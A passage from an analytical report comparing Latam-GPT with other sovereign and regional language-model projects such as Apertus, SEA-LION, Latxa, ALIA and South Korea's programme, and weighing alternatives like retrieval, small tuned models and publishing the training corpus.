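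| SEA-LION, Singapore | From scratch, then four families of base model | 70 billion | Partly open | MIT where the base allows | Amazon and Singtel, for version 3 | Share of about $54 million | At or near the top of its own regional test | Legal help for migrants, developers' projects |
| ALIA and Salamandra, Spain | From scratch | 40 billion | Sources listed, some text released | Apache 2.0 | Public centre in Barcelona | No clear total | No scores on Latam-GPT's tests | Pilots in tax and health |
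| Latxa, Basque Country | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70 billion | Open | Meta's | European public centres | Basque, Spanish and EU grants | 9.5 points above Llama in Basque | Mostly research |
| South Korea's programme | From scratch | 519 billion (January 2026) | Mostly closed | Varies by company | Korean companies | About $390 million | LG's model led the first review | Mostly the developers' own services |
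| Sabiá, Brazil | Llama, for the first large version | 65 billion, for that version | Closed | Paid service | Google, for that version | Private | Near GPT-3.5 in Portuguese in 2023 | Paying customers |
| PatagonIA, Chile | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently closed | Unclear | Unclear | Private | Level with GPT-4.1-mini on LatamQA | Unclear |
| Uruguay's AI centre | Not announced | Not announced | None yet | Not announced | Not announced | Unclear | None yet | None yet |

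### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the closest of these models to the sovereignty that Boric described. The country's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it from scratch with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on the public supercomputer Alps. The partners promised to release the weights, the training code, the data and copies of the model saved during training when they announced the first version in EPFL's *Apertus*. Outsiders can therefore check what data Apertus was trained on.

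Apertus has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as much text, 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about as much computation. Course notes by Samardzic put the training at 6 million chip-hours. At the $4 per chip-hour implied by Latam-GPT's costs, renting that much computing would cost $24 million, about 67 times as much as Latam-GPT's training run. The Swiss team didn't have to rent it because CSCS owns the Alps supercomputer.

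The team also limited its data to public text and removed websites that had opted out of AI training, even those that opted out after the text was collected. The project's conference paper, *Apertus* (2026), describes a training method that keeps the model from reciting its sources. The method skips some tokens when calculating the error, so the model never learns a whole passage word for word.

These limits probably made Apertus somewhat worse. According to the conference paper, it matches or beats open-weight rivals on multilingual tests. But Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that on the team's own benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model is well behind others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the first version was two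 years behind the best US models when it launched.

Ibrahim reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in a year, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derived models. Latam-GPT's 891 downloads aren't a fair comparison, since Hugging Face normally shows one month's downloads of one model. The deployments are better evidence of use. The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with Apertus, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

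Both users had a narrow task and a reason to keep control of the model. Liip, a Zurich agency that uses AI to answer citizens' questions, had not found Apertus ready or used it for clients by September 2026. Its main complaint was that the model's answers weren't always supported by the documents it was given.

The Swiss team published Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, after training the large model on another 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as in Latam-GPT's regional stage. In the model card for Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the team promises new weights at least twice a year, partly to honour requests to delete personal data. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

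Anyone can also chat with the model for free through a site that Public AI describes in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, can choose to send the researchers feedback, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Copuchat served a similar purpose for Latam-GPT, but only briefly.

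### SEA-LION's changes of base

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, is the closest regional parallel to Latam-GPT. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops it with government money and has changed the base model repeatedly. AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network* lists every version.

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It adapted Meta's Llama 3 for version 2, then used Google's Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for version 3, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that CENIA later chose. Version 4 has variants built on Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the small Apertus model. In May 2026 the team moved to Qwen3.6 27B and a small Gemma 4 model for version 4.5, as team member Montalan (2026) announced.

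AI Singapore had already adapted Llama 3.1 70B and started using newer models before Latam-GPT's weights came out. The team was using Google's Gemma before it adopted Alibaba's Qwen and has kept using Gemma since, so it depends on several companies, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents the change as a switch from one supplier to another. If Alibaba didn't release the weights of its next model, AI Singapore would have recent experience with Google's models.

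The team also trains less than it used to. Versions 2 and 3 went through continued pretraining, as Latam-GPT did. For the larger version 4.5 model, the team used only distillation and merging, according to the model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, in this case a 397-billion-parameter Qwen, and merging combines the weights of several models. Newer base models probably handle Southeast Asian languages well enough that another long training run is no longer worth the cost.

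That makes SEA-LION cheap to update, but its newest large model used Alibaba models as both its base and its teacher. AI Singapore's own assets are mostly test sets, example instructions and regional text, which it can reuse with any base model. AI Singapore says in *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* that it has released over a trillion tokens of such text. CENIA has comparable assets but has published few of them.

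The test results are good but hard to interpret. TechNode reports that the Qwen-based version 4 ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a regional test. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that the Gemma-based version ranks fourth of 55 models and first for Tamil and Filipino. AI Singapore wrote the test, and Alibaba and Google both benefit from the publicity. A high rank also doesn't show how much the regional work added, because Qwen or Gemma might have ranked almost as high without it.

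There is less evidence of use for SEA-LION than for Apertus. In *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Thian describes migrant workers in Thailand using the model to understand the law and settle disputes. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) says that more than 200 teams registered for a contest to build applications. The registrations show interest, but many contest projects end after the prizes are awarded.

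Tan, a senior minister of state, said that SEA-LION is not competing with frontier models, which is also CENIA's position. Singapore has put much more money into its model, though. SEA-LION and a speech model, MERaLiON, share a programme of 70 million Singapore dollars (about $54 million), and even a tenth of that would be about ten times Latam-GPT's launch budget.

### Latxa and the value of adaptation

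Latxa is the most useful comparison for judging Latam-GPT's training because both come from the same Llama model. HiTZ, a language-technology centre at the University of the Basque Country, first built it on Llama 2. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) reports a Basque corpus of 4.3 million documents and 4.2 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 splits the same text into fewer pieces, which gives about 3.5 billion tokens, roughly one eighty-fifth of the number used in Latam-GPT's main training stage.

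To develop the newer version, Sainz, Perez and colleagues first compared 18 variants of the 8-billion-parameter Llama in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025). They varied the starting model, the use of Basque text in training, and the language of the training instructions (English, Basque or both). They then applied one of the best recipes to the 70-billion-parameter model, starting from Meta's tuned version and training it on Basque text and English instructions together.

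The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Basque.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Latxa 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque language exams | 43.6 | 68.0 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge of the Basque Country | 53.5 | 77.7 | 24.2 |
| Trivia | 62.5 | 74.2 | 11.7 |
| Public-service exams | 63.3 | 71.6 | 8.3 |
| World knowledge | 83.5 | 87.4 | 3.9 |
| School mathematics | 76.4 | 80.0 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 68.5 | 68.9 | 0.4 |
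| Average of all nine tests | 68.1 | 77.5 | 9.5 |

Latxa made about half as many errors as Llama on local knowledge. Latam-GPT made about 3 per cent fewer errors than Llama on CHOCLO, though CHOCLO isn't a multiple-choice test.

The local and world knowledge questions come from the same test, in the same language and format. Llama already did well on the world questions, so its poor Basque can't be the whole reason it failed the local ones. It lacked local facts, and 3.5 billion tokens were enough to teach it many of them.

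About 1,680 Basque speakers made nearly 13,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They rated Latxa roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and somewhat below GPT-4o, both leading models of 2024.

Adaptation probably helps more with a language that general models handle poorly. The gains were largest where Llama was weakest and were close to zero on MMLU. Llama's training data included far more Spanish than Basque, and with it a great deal of Latin American material, so CENIA had less room to improve the model. Sabiá, a Brazilian model, is some evidence that local facts matter even in a widely spoken language. Its developers concluded in 2023 that most of the benefit of extra training in Portuguese came from knowledge about Brazil rather than better Portuguese.

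But some of the difference may come from the training method. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, Sainz and colleagues got consistently better results starting from Meta's tuned model than from the plain one. The Latam-GPT team started from the plain one. Sainz and colleagues also found that mixing instructions into the training data reduced forgetting. Latxa improved at mathematics in Basque, whereas Latam-GPT trails Meta's tuned model by ten points at mathematics in Spanish. Models trained with the Basque method still showed some forgetting, as they got worse in English and Spanish.

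CENIA could test this by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of its own corpus, mixed with instructions, and running CHOCLO and the mathematics test again. At the price of its first run, that would cost about $12,000. If the mathematics score did not fall and the CHOCLO score rose by more than two points, the recipe was a large part of the problem.

Starting from the tuned model may also help with safety. The small model built on plain Llama gave unsafe answers to 44 per cent of harmful requests in Basque, compared with 24 per cent for the small model built on tuned Llama. All the percentages are multiples of four, so there were probably only 25 requests, and the gap may be just five answers.

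Latxa's results seem to make the strongest case for adaptation in Quechua, Guaraní and the region's other Indigenous languages, which Latam-GPT's first version largely leaves out, but the lack of text is an obstacle. Basque's share of Common Crawl is about a thousandth of English's, and Quechua's is roughly a seventieth of Basque's. Sainz and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to languages with much less material than Basque. A Quechua project would have to start by recording, transcribing and digitising material, and might not have enough to train on for years.

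The Basque work was also cheap. HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2*, a later version with more Basque text, took 16,005 chip-hours on Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, according to its model card. That is about two and a half days on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about $32,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Latxa scores well but has not become popular. The same card shows 45 downloads in a month, though people may be using other versions. The Basque government has still kept funding research. *Developing a Speech Language Model for Basque* (2026), published in October, credits a second round of government funding and computing time in the government's data centre.

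### Spain and South Korea

Spain, which shares a language with most of Latin America, took the more expensive route of training models from scratch. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the Salamandra models and the larger ALIA-40B on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer, in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and about 30 other European languages. ALIA-40B was trained on over 9 trillion tokens. Even if only a tenth of them were Spanish, that would be three times as many tokens as in Latam-GPT's main training stage.

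More Spanish text doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge of Latin America. The Spanish team gave extra weight to the languages of Spain, and nobody seems to have run ALIA on CHOCLO or Trueque. When the government presented ALIA in January 2025, it announced two pilots: an internal assistant for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure early. Both have a named public body and a specific task, which CENIA's planned case studies still lack.

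Spain has built a model from scratch through ALIA, whose funds also supported Latxa, which adapts an existing model. Using both methods is sensible because ALIA gives Spain a base model that isn't licensed from a foreign company, while Latxa gave Basque speakers a better model sooner.

Full independence can cost far more, as South Korea's program shows. In August 2025 its government chose five teams for a sovereign-model competition with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million), roughly 700 times Latam-GPT's launch budget. The teams had to train their own models from scratch, a rule that would have excluded Latam-GPT because it began as a complete Meta model. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model reused the part of a Qwen model that processes images.

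Even this strict rule covers only software, and the Korean teams still train on Nvidia chips, as CENIA did. South Korea also has companies such as LG and SK Telecom that can employ hundreds of AI engineers and sell the results, so the government is adding to private spending. No Latin American country could copy the programme with money alone, because it would also need companies like these.

### National projects in Latin America

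Brazil has the least need for a regional project. It already has nearly 90 per cent of the region's GPUs, and its AI plan for 2024 to 2028 totals 23 billion reais, about $4 billion at the time. Some 60 per cent is for innovation in business, and about a quarter is for infrastructure and development, including a much larger public supercomputer and models in Portuguese. These are planned sums from several public sources, so actual spending may be lower.

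Some models are built specifically for Portuguese. Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, Brazil, made the first Sabiá models in 2023 by training existing models further on Portuguese text, and now sells access to newer ones. Tucano, an academic project, is smaller but more open. Its researchers trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters from scratch and published their Portuguese corpus of about 200 billion tokens. Araujo tested Latam-GPT only in Spanish, so there is no published evidence that it would work better for a Brazilian company than Sabiá.

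PatagonIA, the Chilean Spanish model in the LatamQA results, is a private alternative to Chile's public project. Its developers seem to have published little about how they made it, so it is hard to tell whether they trained their own model or mostly adapted someone else's. A Chilean airline may not care, as long as the service works and someone provides support when it fails. CENIA offers model files and leaves that kind of support to others.

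Uruguay's plan is narrower. Its national AI centre, which opened on 7 September 2026, aims to develop specialised language models for health, farming and education. Barrios (2026) reports in *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar "conocimiento profundo"* that the director, Diego Garagorry, doesn't want Uruguay to compete on scale. Garagorry calls the centre an "Institut Pasteur" of AI, meaning a place that connects universities, the state and industry.

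Governments have good reasons to run such projects while also taking part in Latam-GPT. A health ministry can't easily send patient records to Santiago, but it can let a national centre train on them. Ministers also want the jobs and expertise at home, and a national centre answers to them when priorities change. Prestige surely matters as well, since Chile's president launched Latam-GPT in Chile and countries that join later get less credit for it.

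The regional and national projects could complement each other. Brookings imagines a shared Latam-GPT with small add-ons for each country, such as one for Argentine tax filings and one for Brazil's payment system. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this possible because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes days instead of months. But LoRA works equally well on Gemma or Qwen. Uruguay's centre would have to find Latam-GPT the better starting point, and on current test results it often won't be.

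### What a shared project gains and risks

The main advantage of a regional model over a national one is that countries can pool their text. Honduras or Paraguay would struggle to collect enough for a model of its own, and many documents are useful in several countries. A regional project can also negotiate one contract for all libraries, and use the same text-cleaning software and tests across countries.

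Sharing the cost of Latam-GPT made little difference. Divided equally among 15 participating countries, the launch budget would be about $37,000 each, and even a small country could easily afford several times that. Cost sharing would matter much more for a model trained from scratch. An Apertus-sized training run, at $24 million, would cost each country $1.6 million. Latam-GPT therefore required coordination among many countries for a project that one of them could have paid for alone.

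In practice, Chile has provided most of the support for Latam-GPT, with help from CAF. Rivero lists uneven participation and changes of government that interrupt science policy among the project's main obstacles. Partners that have invested little can also leave more easily.

Brookings uses SEA-LION to argue that cross-country AI projects succeed when they have central governance and deep resources, which Latin America mostly lacks. But SEA-LION is a slightly misleading example because Southeast Asia's governments don't run it jointly. Singapore funds the project and AI Singapore makes the decisions, while people elsewhere provide language expertise, test the models and build on them. Latam-GPT already works somewhat like this, with CENIA in AI Singapore's role but without a comparable budget.

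Rivero worries about the precedent of the UNASUR fibre-optic network, which was never built. Under a plan ministers agreed in 2011, state companies would have linked their national networks in a ring around South America. If one government delays or quits such a project, the ring is incomplete and its neighbours have paid for cables that stop at the border, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

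Latam-GPT is less fragile. If Peru left, the next version might answer questions about Peru less well, but it would still work in Colombia. Version 1.0 already exists, and a dispute between governments can't undo that. The UNASUR network is a better warning about the project's future, because a model needs regular replacement and the project could end without any announcement if the partners stopped sending text.

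A more encouraging precedent is RedCLARA, which has connected the region's university networks since 2004. The European Union paid most of the early costs, and national academic networks ran the connections in their own countries. RedCLARA had users from the start because researchers needed to move data and could see whether the link worked. It also depended less on presidents getting along. CENIA's network of universities is more like RedCLARA than like UNASUR, but it has no long-term outside funder and a much less obvious daily use.

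### Which features go with lasting use?

These projects are too young to settle the question, since SEA-LION is three years old and Apertus is one. So far, the best predictor seems to be whether someone pays a permanent team to keep developing new versions of the model. Apertus and SEA-LION both have public funding for this, and the Basque government has supported several generations of research. CENIA has not announced such funding for a second version of Latam-GPT.

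A model doesn't seem to need training from scratch to attract users. SEA-LION's developers stopped training from scratch after their first version and have kept finding users. High scores don't guarantee use either, as Latxa's few downloads suggest. Ticino adopted a model with known weaknesses because it was good at translation and could handle confidential documents without a foreign provider. A Latin American migration office or court might choose Latam-GPT for the same reason, but only if tests showed that it did that job well.

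Openness helps less directly. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that his team chose Apertus because it could see exactly what data the Swiss had used and how they had trained on it. CENIA could build a later version of Latam-GPT on Apertus, which would free it from Meta's licence and let outsiders inspect the base model's training. The result would probably be worse at mathematics than a model built on Gemma or Qwen, so it would suit a university or an archive better than a bank.

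## Would shared data or applications serve the region better?

For most public services, an application that looks up regional documents would probably help more than a second Latam-GPT. Publishing the project's text and tests would also help, but would do little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The best reason to keep training models is that it teaches people skills they would not learn by using a model.

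### The data-or-model argument

In both posts about the benchmarks, Araujo asks whether the project's lasting contribution is the model or the data. New open models arrive every few weeks, so any set of weights soon falls behind, but developers can use a good collection of text with whichever model is best at the time. In the first post, Araujo suggests curating openly licensed data and supplying it to models when they answer, for example through a "cultural competence" tool that AI agents could call. In the second, Araujo gives the project more credit for building "real training capacity".

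Freddy Vega, who founded the online education company Platzi, thinks Latin American countries should build US models into their national software instead of replicating them, according to *Freddy Vega de Platzi, revela cómo la IA ayudará a superar problemas* (Duran San Juan, 2026). In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) used Latam-GPT's release to ask which steps in technical innovation the region should put first.

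Araujo is right about the weights, since Gemma 4 was already ahead on most tests when Latam-GPT came out. But data ages too, because laws and ministers change. Once a test's answers are public, developers may also train on them, so a high score no longer proves much. CHOCLO would need new questions every year, some of them kept private.

Araujo also treats Latam-GPT's CHOCLO score as a sign of how useful the corpus is. The model scored only 1.9 points higher than Llama, which is weak evidence that other developers would benefit much from training on the same text. The corpus may be more useful in other ways, but outsiders cannot test this because CENIA has not released it.

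### Publishing the text

To publish the corpus, CENIA would have to work out which documents it may republish, check them again for personal data, record where each came from and choose a licence. Google, Alibaba or a Brazilian university could then add the text to their next training run, but they might choose not to.

Spanish speakers have already tried sharing data on a small scale. *The #Somos600M Project* (Grandury, 2024) counted only about 14,000 open training instructions originally written in Spanish. Eighteen teams at an online hackathon then generated 2.3 million examples, on subjects including Guaraní culture and Peru's constitution, and the organisers invited anyone with enough computing power to train on them. The set is only 324 megabytes and was made largely with language models, so it cannot replace library archives.

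Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese models, was released with all its data, training recipes and test code. Hugging Face's *Building Tucano 2* complains that other Portuguese models with private data are nearly impossible to build on. The same complaint applies to Latam-GPT. The problem also affects the wider region. One of the main findings of the 2025 AI index published with CEPAL, the UN commission called ECLAC in English, is that data is plentiful but little of it is available.

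### How retrieval would answer a question about a school rule

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant passages before it answers. Suppose Peru's education ministry extends the time parents have to appeal a final mark from five working days to ten, and a mother asks the ministry's chatbot how long she has. (The rule is invented.)

1. Before anyone asks, a program cuts the ministry's documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
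2. The program turns the mother's question into a vector *q* and compares it with each passage's vector *d*: similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|).
3. It places the few best-matching passages in front of the question and instructs the model to answer from them.
4. The model answers "ten working days", and the chatbot links to the rule.

When the rule changes again, an official replaces one document. With continued pretraining, the team would have to add the new rule to the training text, train the model again, test for forgetting and replace the model in use. The updated model might still answer "five", because years of school handbooks and news articles repeat the old limit. It also could not reliably cite the document its answer came from.

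The table shows estimated costs for 100 million tokens of ministry documents, assuming H200 chips at $4 an hour running at 40 per cent of peak speed. The estimates also assume an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, an answering model with 70 billion, and 2,500 tokens of retrieved text per question.

| | Retrieval | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Processing all the documents once | About $5 | About $120 |
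| Adding one changed rule | Less than a cent | Another training run and more tests |
| Extra computing per million questions | About $1,000 | None |
| Link to the source | Yes | No |
| Likely failure | Finds an outdated or incomplete passage | Mixes old and new rules, or loses other abilities |

Computing costs little with or without retrieval, though a very busy service could spend more on retrieval because the model has to reread the passages for every question. The better reasons to choose retrieval are that the ministry can update an answer the same day and the mother can check it. The ministry still has to remove old rules from the collection, or the search may return them instead of the current ones.

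*Derivation Prompting* (2026) describes a similar system for administrative questions at the engineering school of Uruguay's Universidad de la República. The researchers used 17 pages from the school's website, few enough for one office to check by hand. They tested the system on 135 questions from students' past emails, after removing names and other personal details.

Some public information is in tables rather than documents. A presentation published by CEPAL (2026) describes a planned toolkit that would connect public datasets to AI models, so that the models give correct answers with a link to the source. A chatbot could use the toolkit to look up a date in the official school calendar.

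### What the experiments found

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States in 2024. The models predated those events, and the questions were designed to require combining several facts. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Tuning on questions |
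|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Continued pretraining added 4 to 7 points, and retrieval added 38 to 43. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so a full run of continued pretraining might have raised scores more. The comparison overstates the benefit of tuning on questions, because the practice and test questions covered the same events, and a ministry could not write practice questions for everything parents might ask.

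Models learn facts better when the training text states each one in many ways. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2 the contents of 117 news articles. Training on the original articles helped only modestly. Adding many rephrased versions, including questions and answers, worked almost as well as retrieving the whole article. This supports the Latam-GPT team's decision to generate synthetic text about rare subjects.

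Abonizio and colleagues also found weaknesses in retrieval. Accuracy fell significantly when they split the articles into chunks of 512 tokens. In the Peruvian example, a chunk might contain the ten-day limit but not the exception in the next paragraph. Retrieved news also harmed the model's performance on unrelated questions more than most of the training methods did. A real chatbot could skip the search for such questions, but it would have to recognise them.

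How well retrieval works for questions about Latin America depends heavily on what the system searches. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) used LatamQA to test retrieval from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. This cut a model's errors by 72 per cent, or 78 per cent when the researchers designed the graph with the test in mind. Ordinary retrieval did slightly better still. These gains are far larger than Latam-GPT's on CHOCLO, but the tests differ, and the graph's facts and LatamQA's answers both come from Wikipedia.

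Searching the open web helped much less in *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural facts in several languages. It raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.9, partly because search engines index local sources poorly and partly because models misused what they found. The text that CENIA's team collected from libraries and ministries could supply some of those local sources, so it may be more useful as a searchable collection than as training data.

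CENIA could also use retrieval with Latam-GPT itself. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and gave them text collections of different sizes to search. A collection with one token per parameter typically provided 91 per cent of the largest gain they observed. Searching text that a model had already seen in training still provided 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of new text. If the first result holds for much larger models, Latam-GPT would need a collection of about 70 billion tokens, a little under a quarter of the text in its main training stage.

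### Small models for one service

A public body could also tune a small open model for a single job, such as answering questions about school enrolment. Staff would collect real questions, write correct answers, train the model on most of these pairs and keep the rest for testing. The body could then run the model on one ordinary server, so parents' questions would stay in the building.

Tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 such examples would take about half an hour on one H200 and cost about $2, assuming 500 tokens per example and three passes over the data. Writing the examples at five minutes each would take one person about five months, so nearly all the cost is staff time.

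The results of this kind of tuning are mixed. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) lists an experiment that used consumer graphics chips to tune a model for Mexican compliance questions. The tuning added knowledge, but the model failed to generalise to Mexican dialect. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) tuned an already tuned model further on cultural data, and the model's scores on five measures changed by between +0.2 and −5.0 points. A tuned model also goes out of date when the rules change. Tuning a model to ask for missing details and answer in plain Spanish, and using retrieval for the rules, makes more sense.

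### What training teaches

In *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch*, Nogueira argues against relying on applications. Products that only add an interface to a foreign company's model can disappear when that company changes its prices or terms. Nogueira says mastering training takes hundreds of runs with smaller models, experience that writing prompts doesn't provide. The proposed Brazilian programme would spend 266 million reais (about $53 million) over 18 months, starting with 20 teams and ending with three. It aims to build a skilled workforce rather than a rival to the best US models.

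Nogueira runs Maritaca AI, which sells the Sabiá models and would compete for that money, but the point about skills is sound, and Soto has made a similar one. But people can get much of this practice from small experiments that cost a few thousand dollars each. A ministry also needs people who understand search, security and testing, and building a retrieval service teaches those skills.

Public institutions disagree about what to do first. The Inter-American Development Bank's model policy, *Modelo de referencia para politicas de IA en el sector publico*, starts with AI adoption in government and puts research in an annex, describing it as the basis of "future sovereignty". A session at LACIGF, the regional internet governance forum, put more weight on sustained public investment and cooperation on data, talent and computing, because no country in the region could match the global technology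 centres alone.

Retrieval also needs a model, but a ministry that uses a downloaded one can later swap it for another without rebuilding the document collection. A ministry running Qwen on its own computers also pays Alibaba nothing. Florez's warning that "whoever owns the models captures the productivity surplus" while everyone else pays rent is true of paid services, but not of this arrangement.

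### Who should have a say over the data?

Florez's warning applies more clearly to open data. If CENIA published the corpus without conditions, US and Chinese companies could train on it for free and sell the improved models back to the region. Latin Americans would get better answers from the models they already use, but the libraries and newspapers might get nothing.

CENIA could offer a licence that is free for schools, researchers and small local companies but paid for large companies. The Nwulite Obodo licence, developed in Africa, similarly asks users in rich countries to share benefits with the communities behind the data. Such terms are hard to enforce because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. US companies may also argue that they need no licence, since two US judges ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. Giving companies the files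 only after they sign a contract would be safer than posting them online.

Retrieval gives contributors more control than training does. A library could keep its archive on its own server, answer searches from approved services and require a link to each source. If the library withdrew a document, those services would stop using it, whereas nobody can reliably remove one archive from a trained model. The library would have to pay for the server, so this would suit a national library better than a village museum.

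Permission from the institution that holds an Indigenous community's material may not be enough. A university might own the copyright in a recording of a Quechua ceremony that the community never agreed to share with a software company. UNESCO, in a report on AI and Indigenous peoples in Latin America, stresses inclusive participation in developing and using AI. That participation is meaningful only if communities can refuse a use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of its speech recordings and licenses them for purposes that benefit Māori. A Quechua organisation could similarly allow a school translation tool, refuse an advertising company and ask for a share of any income.

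### Which claims would each option serve?

The table compares the options on the four claims that supporters make for sovereign AI.

| Option | Representation | Capability | Autonomy | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish text and tests | Potentially large, if developers use them | Skills in curating and testing | Little | Little, unless large companies pay |
| Retrieval | Strong where the documents exist | Skills in building services | Some, with a downloaded model | Local companies can sell services |
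| Small tuned models | Limited to one service | Some training skills | Some, with a downloaded model | Local companies can sell services |
| Another Latam-GPT | Small gain so far | Most training skills | Some, but it needs a base model | Unproven |

Publishing data has the widest reach because it could improve the models that most Latin Americans already use, but foreign developers would decide whether that happened. A ministry can start a retrieval service with documents it already owns, without waiting for those developers or for CENIA. None of these options gives the region its own base model, so autonomy would still depend on keeping copies of good open models and having people who can run them.
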